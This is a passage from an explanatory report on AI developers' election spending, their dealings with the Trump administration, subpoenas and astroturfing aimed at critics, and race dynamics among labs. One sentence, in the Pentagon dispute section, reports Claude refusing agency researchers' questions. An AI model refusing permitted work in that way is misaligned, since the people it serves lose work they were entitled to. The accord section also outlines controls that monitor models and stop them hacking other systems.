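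These losses do not show that AI money hurts candidates, because Graham, Buckhout and Flint were all Republicans running in a year when Democrats won at least 228 House seats and 54 Senate seats, according to The American Conservative's *Dems Score Stunning Midterm Wins*. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* had described Flint's district as reliably Republican. Public First also lost several Republican races, while Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety bills, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, won seats with its help.

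Money can matter more in a primary, where voters know less about the candidates. In a safe seat, the primary usually decides who goes to Congress, so a group could change the result without entering a close general election. Public First spent over $1.6 million on Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who narrowly survived a primary challenge. But Leading the Future often chose favourites. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reports that Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma were already front-runners with Trump's support when the group backed them for the Senate. Public First's network also backed Hern, so the two networks were not always on opposite sides.

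A donor who wants access to likely winners can still benefit from supporting them. Leading the Future backed Representative Jay Obernolte in a primary on 2 June, two days before he released a draft law to override state AI rules. The timing does not show that the money influenced the draft, since the group said it chose him for his existing work on AI.

Winning candidates may also disagree with the groups that helped them. McAdams, one of Leading the Future's largest beneficiaries, said he wanted federal guardrails for AI. The network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then publicly supported state AI regulation.

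### How each side defends its spending

Leading the Future says it wants a "strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework". Brockman wrote in 2025 that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation". Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance answers that industry leaders "pay lip service to regulation" while funding a group that attacks candidates who support it. His criticism fits the Bores race well but other races less well, since the network also backed candidates who want federal rules, including Obernolte, whose later FRONTIER Act would let the government suspend a dangerous model.

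After the election the network's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate and therefore a broad coalition. Public First needs a majority in the House, 60 senators and usually the president's signature to pass the regulation it wants, while Leading the Future can block a bill with 41 senators. But Leading the Future also wants Congress to preempt state laws, and a bill to do that would face the same obstacles.

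In February Anthropic (2026) defended its first donation by saying that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing AI safeguards. It said that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models, and that the policies it supported were not for its own benefit because they would bring more scrutiny of companies like Anthropic. That argument is a fair defence of the safety rules, which would impose costs on Anthropic. It is much weaker for export controls on chips, which Anthropic also supported and which would hold back its Chinese competitors.

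Some critics reject both networks because of their industry funding. *AI Is the New AIPAC* (Andrabi, 2026) uses Foushee's primary to argue that companies like Anthropic are funding a new kind of election spending, as deceptive as the pro-Israel lobby's. NDTV Profit also describes both networks as promoters of AI that rely largely on tech money. Much of the known funding does come from the industry, but the networks want different laws. A legislator who fears an expensive campaign by Leading the Future may be more willing to propose an AI bill if Public First can pay for a defence.

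The objection is stronger when it is about disclosure. A voter who saw a Jobs and Democracy advertisement for Foushee could not learn from the committee's filings whether an AI executive, an investor or someone with no connection to the industry had paid for it.

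## Relations with the second Trump administration

AI companies and their leaders could win goodwill in Washington by spending on elections or by helping to pay for Donald Trump's second inauguration in January 2025.

### Gifts, Stargate and jobs

Meta, Amazon, Google and Nvidia each gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural committee. Microsoft announced a gift of the same size, twice what it had given for Joe Biden's inauguration. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave $1 million of his own money. Elon Musk had already spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump, according to The Korea Times' *Silicon Valley faces Democratic reckoning after betting on Trump* (2026). Musk then ran the administration's cost-cutting drive.

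Most of the same companies had cooperated with Biden. In July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the start-up Inflection AI promised the White House that they would have outsiders help test their models before release, protect the models' weights and develop ways to label AI-generated material. Nvidia and others joined in September. These promises were voluntary, but in October Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

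In the table, a dash means that no gift or agreement of that kind is documented.

| | Biden's 2023 commitments | Trump's 2025 inauguration | Pentagon AI agreement, summer 2025 | Trump's 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | $1 million from Altman | Up to $200 million | Signed |
| Anthropic | Signed | — | Up to $200 million | Signed |
| Google | Signed | $1 million | Up to $200 million | Signed |
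| Meta | Signed | $1 million | — | Signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | $1 million announced | — | Did not sign |
| Amazon | Signed | $1 million | — | Did not sign |
| Nvidia | Signed | $1 million | — | Signed |
| xAI | Did not sign | — | Up to $200 million | Signed |

On 21 January 2025, the day after the inauguration, Altman joined Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion of private money on data centres over four years. The heads of SoftBank and Oracle, two of OpenAI's partners, were also there. Altman told Trump that they could not have done it without him, although work on the first site, in Texas, had begun under Biden. The announcement let Trump claim a large investment in his first week and gave OpenAI his public support for its building plans.

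Altman, Brockman, Zuckerberg and the heads of Google and Microsoft dined with Trump at the White House that September, but Amodei and Musk were absent. The administration was also collecting company pledges on AI education. Nvidia promised $25 million over five years for schools, according to the White House's *Major Organizations Commit to Supporting AI Education* (2025).

The Pentagon's 2025 agreements are poor evidence of political favour, because Anthropic got the same $200 million ceiling as Musk's xAI even though it had just opposed the administration over state AI laws.

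Meta went furthest in appointing people Trump liked. It had reason to worry about Trump, who had threatened Zuckerberg with prison during the 2024 campaign. In January 2025 it agreed to pay $22 million to Trump's presidential library as part of a lawsuit settlement, according to Hindustan Times' *She Brought Meta and Trump Together*. It also put Dana White, a friend of Trump's who runs the UFC fighting league, on its board. A year later it made Dina Powell McCormick, a former Trump adviser, its president, and Trump called her "a great choice".

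### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for the spread of state AI laws. *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) reports that Sacks also accused the company of keeping Democratic-aligned staff to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda".

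Amodei replied with a public statement a week later. He said Anthropic agreed with the administration on most AI policy, citing the company's Pentagon contract and its praise for the AI Action Plan. He said the company preferred a federal standard to state laws. He also noted that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, exempted developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue, so it would not burden start-ups.

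That is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wanted rules to crush small competitors, but a weaker answer to the charge of fear-mongering, because a sincere warning can still help the company that gives it. However, Sacks offered no evidence of motive, and the incidents of summer 2026 made the warnings harder to dismiss as invention. He was partly right about staff. Anthropic had hired several people from Biden's administration, but in February 2026 it also appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board.

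### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's most serious conflict with the government was about how the military could use Claude. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted access for "all lawful purposes".

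Talks failed, and on 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hours later OpenAI announced an agreement for classified military work. OpenAI said the agreement contained similar limits, but the company accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had refused.

On 3 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, which let him bar its products from military contracts. Anthropic sued in two courts, and they reached different results:

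- On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled against the designation under the narrower law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system. The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), and permanently blocked the designation.
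- On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second law covers risks from "any person", so the majority held that the government did not have to show hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought it did.

The appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and it deferred to the government on national security. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The ruling therefore shows that Hegseth could legally exclude Anthropic, but it is weak evidence that Claude was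 dangerous to the military.

The courts also disagreed about motive. Unlike the California judge, the Washington majority concluded that Hegseth's order followed from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with its public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. A developer therefore risks its business with federal contractors by criticising the government, if the California judge is right, or by insisting on limits that the military rejects, if the Washington court is right. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation of Supply-Chain* warns that the government could now use this power against other American suppliers that restrict their technology.

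Anthropic had challenged the appeals ruling by mid-November, but the Pentagon could still exclude its products in the meantime. According to Mondaq's analysis, contractors do not have to remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. The California injunction still blocks the wider designation.

### The September accord

Four days after losing in Washington, Anthropic joined Trump in a safety agreement. Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Brockman and Google's Sundar Pichai signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It describes four layers of control that each company should have:

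- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and stop them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding and sets no deadline or penalty. It names no auditor, so each company can evidently choose its own, and it does not specify a common testing method. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026) notes that the accord does not support turning the promises into law immediately, and says only that this may make sense "over time".

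Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, written by a former negotiator of binding national security agreements with companies, objects to the phrase "we believe each company should" in the AI accord signed by Trump and industry leaders. The accord uses the firmer word "will" only in a promise to meet regularly about standards. The criticism is mostly fair, but the full text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* also says that the companies "are committed to doing this". A company that ignored the accord would break a public promise. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that falsely claimed to have carried out the controls could still face legal consequences.

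The accord's commitments are weaker than what Anthropic and OpenAI had promised earlier that month, when both agreed to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. The accord is also less detailed than the 2023 commitments, though it adds a role for company boards. The regular meetings may create antitrust problems. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over alleged coordination between the companies to slow AI development.

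### An inquiry and a task force

The accord's signatories still faced investigation. An FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry to Reuters the next day, though Axios reported that it had been under way for weeks. Infobae reports that the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI formal demands for information about safety incidents and privacy policies. Such demands are not findings of wrongdoing, and the FTC has announced no result.

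On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. It has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

Clayton's three colleagues on the force have different histories with the AI companies. Andrew Ferguson chairs the FTC, which is investigating the companies. Emil Michael led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic. Scott Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, one of the main donors to Leading the Future. The force will consult AI companies as well as consumers and religious groups, which gives the companies another official way to lobby the administration, though Anthropic may expect a less favorable reception than the others.

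### The turn to Democrats

Several companies began preparing for a Democratic Congress before the midterms. SpaceX, which owns xAI, retained five lobbyists from a bipartisan firm, starting 1 October. Business Today's *Elon Musk hires Democratic lobbyists as SpaceX braces for Washington scrutiny* reports that the five include a former deputy chief of staff to Senator Maria Cantwell, who is due to lead the Senate Commerce Committee. After the election, Musk said he was "not MAGA".

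Meta announced on 20 October that Joel Kaplan, its Republican head of global affairs, would leave in 2027, according to CNA's *Meta's global affairs officer Joel Kaplan to leave company after 15 years*. It also hired several Democrats, including a former aide to John Kerry. But the German article *Die neuen Powerplayer bei Meta* notes that it hired Republicans too, and Powell McCormick is taking over Kaplan's duties. Soon after the vote, Meta brought Democratic politicians, including Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, to an event where blind veterans tried its smart glasses. It had promoted the same project around Trump's birthday in June.

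As well as making new contacts, OpenAI prepared new proposals. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that its policy staff had been saving up ideas since August to release after the election. The plans include mandatory "speed limits" for the most powerful AI and state laws giving communities a say over data centres, which OpenAI wants to rename "AI compute campuses". Chris Lehane said the company was treating safety as urgent because AI capabilities were advancing rapidly.

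Nvidia looked for Democratic lobbyists and outside lawyers in November, before Huang's testimony on chip smuggling and just after its ties to Trump had become more conspicuous. Lau and colleagues report that Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November during the Megaspeed scandal, and that the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed directors to do so. Senate Democrats want to know why the president intervened.

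Business leaders in general were also shifting their donations toward Democrats. HeadTopics' *Corporate America shifts donations and lobbying back toward Democrats ahead of midterms* reports an analysis by The Economist of donations by business leaders and their families. Democrats received 33 per cent of the money in the second quarter of 2026, up from 31 per cent in 2025. Excluding the ten biggest donors, the Democratic share rose from 36 to 51 per cent. The figures cover all industries, so they cannot show how AI executives donated.

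### Adaptation or agreement?

These companies may have been adapting to whoever governed, or they may have agreed with Trump's policies. The answer differs by company.

Musk backed Trump before anyone knew who would win, so he was not adapting to a new government. SpaceX's use of Democratic lobbyists looks much more like adaptation. Musk's support for Trump, like his midterm donations, is weak evidence of what xAI wanted from AI policy.

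OpenAI carried some policy requests over from the Biden administration and changed other positions as the politics shifted. It was already asking Biden's White House for help with power and data centres in 2024, and Biden ordered agencies to offer federal land for them a week before he left office. Stargate continued that request under Trump. OpenAI's safety proposals followed politics more closely, moving from a licensing agency under Biden to a "light touch" under Trump and "speed limits" just before a Democratic victory. The attack on Hugging Face gave OpenAI a real reason to change its position in 2026, and Lehane called for mandatory rules two months before the vote. But OpenAI held proposals back until after an election, which suggests that political considerations also affected its timing.

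Meta had opposed strict AI rules before Trump returned to office, so it already agreed with him on much of AI policy. It adapted mainly in other ways, such as hiring his allies and ending its American fact-checking programme. Nvidia opposed broad chip controls under both presidents and mostly changed whose support it sought. Microsoft and Google donated to Biden's inauguration as well as Trump's, which suggests that they habitually give to whoever wins. Microsoft had also proposed licences for powerful models in 2023, when Biden's government was more open to them. Amazon's donation to Trump's inauguration is, on its own, weak evidence that the company adapted to him.

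The view that developers adapted to the administration fits Anthropic least well, because the company publicly opposed the administration on state laws and chips and gave up military business over two uses of Claude. But it did adapt in smaller ways, stressing its agreement with Trump when Sacks attacked it and signing an accord much weaker than the law it was asking Congress to pass.

### Gifts and policy gains

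After the companies' gifts, Trump made several policy changes they wanted. He revoked Biden's order on AI, sped up permits for data centres, allowed more chip sales to China and, in December 2025, ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

That sequence alone does not show that donors received favorable policies in exchange for their gifts. In July 2024, months before the inauguration gifts, the Republican platform had already promised to repeal Biden's AI order. Some donors also suffered setbacks soon after giving. In April 2025 the government restricted Nvidia's H20 sales to China, and the FTC took Meta to trial in an antitrust case that began in Trump's first term and that Meta later won.

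Gifts can still buy access, or protection from a president who punishes companies that displease him. Proving an exchange would take evidence of what each side asked for and promised, such as messages or testimony. Democrats may be able to get some of this evidence after 3 January, when they take control of committees that can demand internal documents and question executives under oath.

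## How companies deal with advocacy groups and critics

An AI company involved in an American civil lawsuit can demand internal documents from its critics, even if they aren't part of the case. Its lawyers can send them a subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents or testimony, without a judge's prior approval. The recipient can object or ask the court to cancel it, but will usually need a lawyer to do so.

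### The 2025 subpoenas

In April 2025, OpenAI filed counterclaims against Elon Musk, a co-founder who was suing to stop the company from becoming a for-profit business. In *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, Field (2025) counted at least seven nonprofits that the company later subpoenaed. The table shows some of what OpenAI wanted from four of them. The others were Ekō, the Future of Life Institute and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI).

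| Recipient | Its dealings with OpenAI | What OpenAI asked for |
|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project | Organised an open letter about the restructuring | Every funder, with dates and amounts; documents about OpenAI's structure |
| Encode | Worked on SB 53; filed a brief against the restructuring | Documents about SB 53 and its "potential impact on OpenAI" |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Seemed to oppose the restructuring, according to OpenAI | Reportedly, documents about SB 1047 and AB 501, a bill that might have blocked the restructuring |
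| San Francisco Foundation | Asked the state to protect the OpenAI nonprofit's assets | Any ties to Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or Meta; everything about OpenAI's structure |

The Midas Project had one employee, its founder Tyler Johnston, and had taken in less than $75,000 the year before. He said he would not have minded a question about Musk's money. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, OpenAI also demanded his communications with journalists, lawmakers, other advocacy groups and former OpenAI employees, some of whom had spoken to him in confidence.

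On 10 October, Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* that Nathan Calvin was accusing OpenAI of intimidation. Calvin is general counsel of Encode, which then had a staff of three. Governor Newsom had signed the law, SB 53, less than two weeks earlier.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that there was "quite a lot more to the story". He said Musk was trying to damage OpenAI for his own financial benefit, and that Encode had joined in by filing its brief in Musk's case. He wrote that the other groups also seemed to oppose the restructuring, and that Musk could in theory be backing them.

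Once Encode had filed a brief, OpenAI had a reason to ask who was paying for Encode's work. But even if Musk had been paying, it is hard to see why a case about OpenAI's corporate structure required Encode's messages about a state safety law. Lawyers often ask for more than they expect to get, so the request may not have been meant to intimidate, but a small nonprofit still needs legal help to narrow it. The San Francisco Foundation says it had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

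Kwon also wrote that OpenAI "did not oppose SB53" and had only commented on how to harmonise it with other standards. This is consistent with the company's August letter to Newsom, but OpenAI sought a concession in that letter, which gave it its own reasons to want to know how Encode was lobbying for the bill.

Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, publicly criticised the subpoenas. Writing in a personal capacity and "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career", he said that they didn't "seem great" and that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He later became the company's chief futurist and then left, according to the newsletter Obsolete.

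### What came of the subpoenas

OpenAI sought evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy the company and any part Meta played in it. On 29 August, Koenig (2025) reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that a federal magistrate judge had ruled that this evidence must wait. The judge objected to the scope of what OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening". The order is good evidence that OpenAI asked for too much, but it concerned Musk's offer and did not decide whether each nonprofit had to comply with its subpoena. The Future of Life Institute received its subpoena on 2 October, after the order.

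By that October Johnston had avoided handing over everything OpenAI wanted. He had also tried to buy legal insurance but couldn't find an insurer. At least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

The restructuring went ahead after the attorneys general of California and Delaware approved it that month with conditions on oversight, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026) reports that OpenAI later defeated Musk at trial. Neither outcome settles whether Musk had backed any of the groups.

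James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, compared OpenAI's subpoenas to Musk's lawsuits against nonprofits that criticised X, his social network. X sued one of these nonprofits, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, in 2023, and a federal judge dismissed the case in 2024. X later merged with the AI developer xAI, so OpenAI and xAI both belong to corporate groups that have used the courts against critics.

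### Complaints, and who pays the critics

The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that Encode, CANI and several other groups faced subpoenas as well as complaints from OpenAI. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for the company, said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest. Readers cannot judge from this press account whether a group broke a disclosure rule, so it is weaker evidence than the text of a complaint would be. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model in breach of SB 53, which the company denied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

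OpenAI is right that the funding of advocacy groups matters. Legislators should be able to learn whether a nonprofit that criticises a company is funded by one of that company's competitors. Some of the money comes from people with a stake in the industry. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research in 2015, long before he founded xAI. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the institute, led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, whose philanthropy supports many AI safety groups, also invested early in Anthropic.

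These ties do not show that Anthropic or Musk controls what the groups say. The Future of Life Institute organised the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which would have held back Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

Anthropic's clearest financial link to an advocacy group is its gifts to Public First Action, starting with $20 million in February 2026. HR NEWS reports that the group's founders include Brad Carson, whose other group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, attacked the June 2026 draft law on preemption. So when Carson criticises a federal bill, it is reasonable to mention that Anthropic is a major funder of one of his groups. But the funding does not prove David Sacks's charge that Anthropic is pursuing regulatory capture, since Anthropic may be funding people who already agreed with it.

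Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue but does not disclose all its donors, according to *The Influence Machine*. Objections to secret money in the rival network, Leading the Future, therefore apply to Public First Action too.

### Paid influencers and anonymous accounts

Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, paid for an influencer campaign about China. The campaign became public because a marketing agency offered the journalist Taylor Lorenz money to take part, and she wrote about it for WIRED. Agencies offered some influencers $5,000 for a single TikTok video. They also sought "left-of-center" influencers with a mostly female audience interested in lifestyle and family. The advertisements did not disclose who was funding them.

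Lorenz's account is strong evidence because she received an offer herself and an agency staff member explained the aim to her. The agency said it reported directly to Leading the Future's Josh Vlasto.

Whether OpenAI funded Build American AI is disputed. Nathan Leamer, who runs the group, told Transformer in a text message on 3 May 2026 that four entities funded him for the project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". OpenAI and Leading the Future denied that OpenAI had given any money. Leamer had no obvious reason to invent a funder, but he may have meant OpenAI's president, Brockman, when he said "OpenAI". Build American AI does not publish its donors, so outsiders cannot check who funded it.

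An OpenAI spokesperson also said that Brockman and his wife had not donated to Build American AI. Leamer said that Leading the Future funds his group, so some of the $25 million the couple gave that super PAC may have reached Build American AI indirectly.

On 1 June OpenAI published a post asking groups that campaign on AI not to use "tactics like astroturfing", or disguising a paid campaign as ordinary public opinion. Days later Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor had been running anonymous accounts on X that Johnston and Lorenz had exposed. Obsolete describes two accounts that the pair linked to the group. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who worry about AI, while "John Doomer" posed as one and posted a picture of an assault rifle. The second account could have made peaceful critics look dangerous, though the admission does not establish that this was its purpose.

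### The AI-generated news site

In April 2026, Calvin received an email from a "Michael Chen", who said he was reporting on a Tennessee AI bill for *The Wire by Acutus*. The email already contained the article's full title, and Chen would only interview him in writing. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, says in *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* that Chen had contacted it in February about "escalating anti-AI radicalism".

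Calvin sent the email to Johnston, whose report, *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, appeared on 24 April in Model Republic, a publication of The Midas Project. Johnston describes running all 94 of the news site's articles through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. It classed 69 per cent as fully AI-generated, 28 per cent as partly AI-generated and the remaining three articles as entirely human-written.

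Detectors make mistakes, but Johnston also found evidence in code that the site sent to every visitor's browser. The code included a form with a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and a box for suggesting questions to an "AI interviewer". The site's public data recorded how each article went through an automated review. Someone typically worked through all the flagged problems in 44 seconds and published the article 10 seconds later. The site published 42 articles that the review still marked as needing revision.

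Johnston's evidence about who was behind the site is weaker. He found only four posts on X that linked to it. Patrick Hynes, president of the Republican public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them. Acutus articles often favoured Novus clients, and one quoted Hynes without disclosing any connection. Another Novus client was Targeted Victory, a consulting firm whose chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded Leading the Future.

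Johnston inferred from this that "OpenAI's super PAC" might be using the site. Futurism called the connections striking but "not a smoking gun". Leading the Future then said that a vendor appeared to have used Acutus without its knowledge and that it had ended the vendor's contract.

The evidence shows that software wrote most of the site, and the super PAC's statement indicates that one of its contractors used it. The links to Novus make the firm the most likely operator. Nobody has shown that Leading the Future ordered the articles or that OpenAI paid for them. Johnston may not be a neutral source, since OpenAI had subpoenaed him the year before, but anyone could inspect the files behind his main technical findings.

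Acutus failed as propaganda. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that the site had almost no readers and had published nothing new since its exposure. But it could still do harm. While attacking the AI safety campaigner John Sherman over a remark about burning data centres, Acutus said it had contacted his video firm's clients to ask if they would keep working with him.

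### The ballot-measure agreement

OpenAI has also negotiated with a critic, the child advocacy group Common Sense Media. In 2025 OpenAI's lobbyists opposed a California bill on children and chatbots that the group had co-sponsored, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*. Newsom vetoed the bill that October. Both sides then planned ballot measures to put to California voters. CalMatters (2026) found that OpenAI's version largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's would have banned children from using some AI systems.

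On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026), which wrote the text, said the act would require companies to use technology to estimate or verify users' ages, ban advertising aimed at children, and stop chatbots from fostering emotional dependency in children or simulating romance with them. The merged proposal went well beyond OpenAI's first version.

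In the merged text, Common Sense Media also gave up a proposed ban on phones in schools and a clause letting parents and children sue AI companies, according to an unattributed report on the site of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. The same report, citing two people with knowledge of the deal, says OpenAI planned to spend at least $10 million to get the measure on the ballot.

LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that other child-safety groups considered the protections inadequate. More than two dozen organisations, including Encode, asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure while legislators worked on a bill. They wrote in a letter that the measure defined harm too narrowly and limited families' ability to bring claims, according to Decrypt. The measure would also have amended the state constitution, which legislators cannot change as easily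 as an ordinary law.

Common Sense Media's decision was defensible, because the bill it had supported had failed and a contest against OpenAI would have been expensive. OpenAI gained a respected ally and avoided a right-to-sue clause, which was probably the provision that could have cost it the most. Both sides announced the agreement and published its main terms, so it is better documented than most of OpenAI's dealings with critics, but there is no public record of what each side asked for in the talks.

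### Effects on advocacy

No published study has measured whether these tactics reduced advocacy. Grimmelmann expected the subpoenas to have a chilling effect, and the legal costs and Johnston's insurance problem make that plausible. Yet Encode later opposed OpenAI's ballot measure, and Johnston published his investigations of Leading the Future's network after OpenAI subpoenaed him.

Those examples cannot rule out a chilling effect. Groups that speak publicly about a subpoena are probably the hardest to intimidate, and a small charity that decides not to criticise a company leaves no record of the decision. A better test would compare what the subpoenaed groups published, raised and spent before and after 2025 with the same figures for similar groups that were not subpoenaed.

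OpenAI's employees may have had more influence on the company than the nonprofits did. After employees questioned its lobbying and its links to the super PAC in May 2026, OpenAI published its post on astroturfing. Transformer reports that around the same time, OpenAI dropped its support for the Illinois bill limiting developers' liability and endorsed a stronger one, SB 315. The timing does not prove that employees caused either decision, but AI researchers are scarce, and OpenAI would find it much harder to replace them than to ignore a nonprofit.

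## Explanations for the gap between stated beliefs and policy positions

Companies that warn about the same dangers have behaved very differently when governments proposed rules. The table compares what six frontier developers and their leaders have said with what they asked for and paid for. In the last column, "large" means a company resisted a rule no stricter than one it had proposed itself, and "moderate" means it asked for less than its leaders' warnings seemed to require. These ratings are judgements. A dash marks a missing record.

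| | Speeches | Written proposals | Bills and rules | Lobbying | Election money | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Licensing agency (2023); "light touch" (2025); slower pace (2026) | Voluntary tests (2025); mandatory tests and audits (2026) | Opposed SB 1047; supported the RAISE Act at signing | Reports give no side | None from the company; $25 million from its president and his wife to Leading the Future | Large until 2025, smaller since |
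| Anthropic | Mandatory tests (2023); disclosure (2025); binding tests and a slower pace (2026) | Disclosure law (2025); outside evaluation (2026) | Sought weaker enforcement in SB 1047, then leaned in favour; endorsed SB 53 | Reports give no side | $40 million to a pro-safeguards group, not for use in elections | Moderate until 2025, smaller since |
| Google | AI chief signed the extinction statement (2023) | Preemption of state laws (2025); industry standards body (2026) | Opposed SB 1047 unless amended | Reportedly for the 2025 moratorium | Company PAC gives to both parties | Moderate |
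| Microsoft | Chief executive backed independent auditors (2026) | Licences for powerful models (2023) | Neutral on SB 1047; asked EU governments to drop independent experts | Reportedly for the 2025 moratorium | Company PAC gives to both parties | Large in 2023 |
| Meta | Leaders dismissed extinction fears (2023) | Freely downloadable models (2025) | Opposed SB 1047; refused the EU code | Reportedly for the 2025 moratorium | $65 million planned for state elections | Small |
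| xAI | Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace (2026) | — | Supported SB 1047; sued over laws on training data and discrimination | Hard to separate from SpaceX's | Over $445 million from Musk, who has many other interests | Small on catastrophic risks |

A small gap does not make a company responsible. Meta's record is consistent mainly because its leaders never said that AI needed strict rules.

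### Two firms in a race

Competition is probably the most familiar explanation. A developer that slows down alone loses customers, staff and investors to its rivals, and because those rivals carry on, the danger hardly falls.

A game with invented numbers makes the argument more exact. Two firms compete for a market worth 100. If they both race or both slow down, they get 50 each. If only one slows down, it gets 20 and the other gets 80. A serious accident would cost each firm 60. The chance of an accident is 10 per cent if both slow down, 30 per cent if one races and 50 per cent if both race. Each firm's expected payoff is its share of the market minus its expected loss from an accident.

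| | Firm B slows down | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A slows down | 44 each | A gets 2, B gets 62 |
| Firm A races | A gets 62, B gets 2 | 20 each |

A gets 18 more by racing than by slowing down, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 20 each, although they would get 44 each if they both slowed down.

A law that made both firms slow down would more than double their payoffs, so they should lobby for it. The game explains why neither firm slows down alone, but not, by itself, why either would oppose a rule that binds both.

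*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) reaches a related result with a different game, in which one company builds a general-purpose model and another adapts it for a particular field. Suitable safety standards for both companies act as a commitment that neither could make alone, and improve both safety and performance. But a weak standard for only the second company can make the technology less safe. The paper supports the general idea that firms can gain from binding rules, but because its two companies are partners in a supply chain, it does not show that rival labs would.

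### Why firms might oppose a rule that binds both

A foreign developer that the law does not cover can change the result. In this example, it takes 50 of the 100 if both domestic firms slow down, and nothing if they keep racing. It keeps racing under the law, so the chance of an accident falls only to 40 per cent. Each domestic firm can then expect 1 under the law (25 from its half of the remaining 50, minus an expected accident loss of 24) and 20 without it, so both oppose the law. They would still support it if the foreign developer took less than 12.

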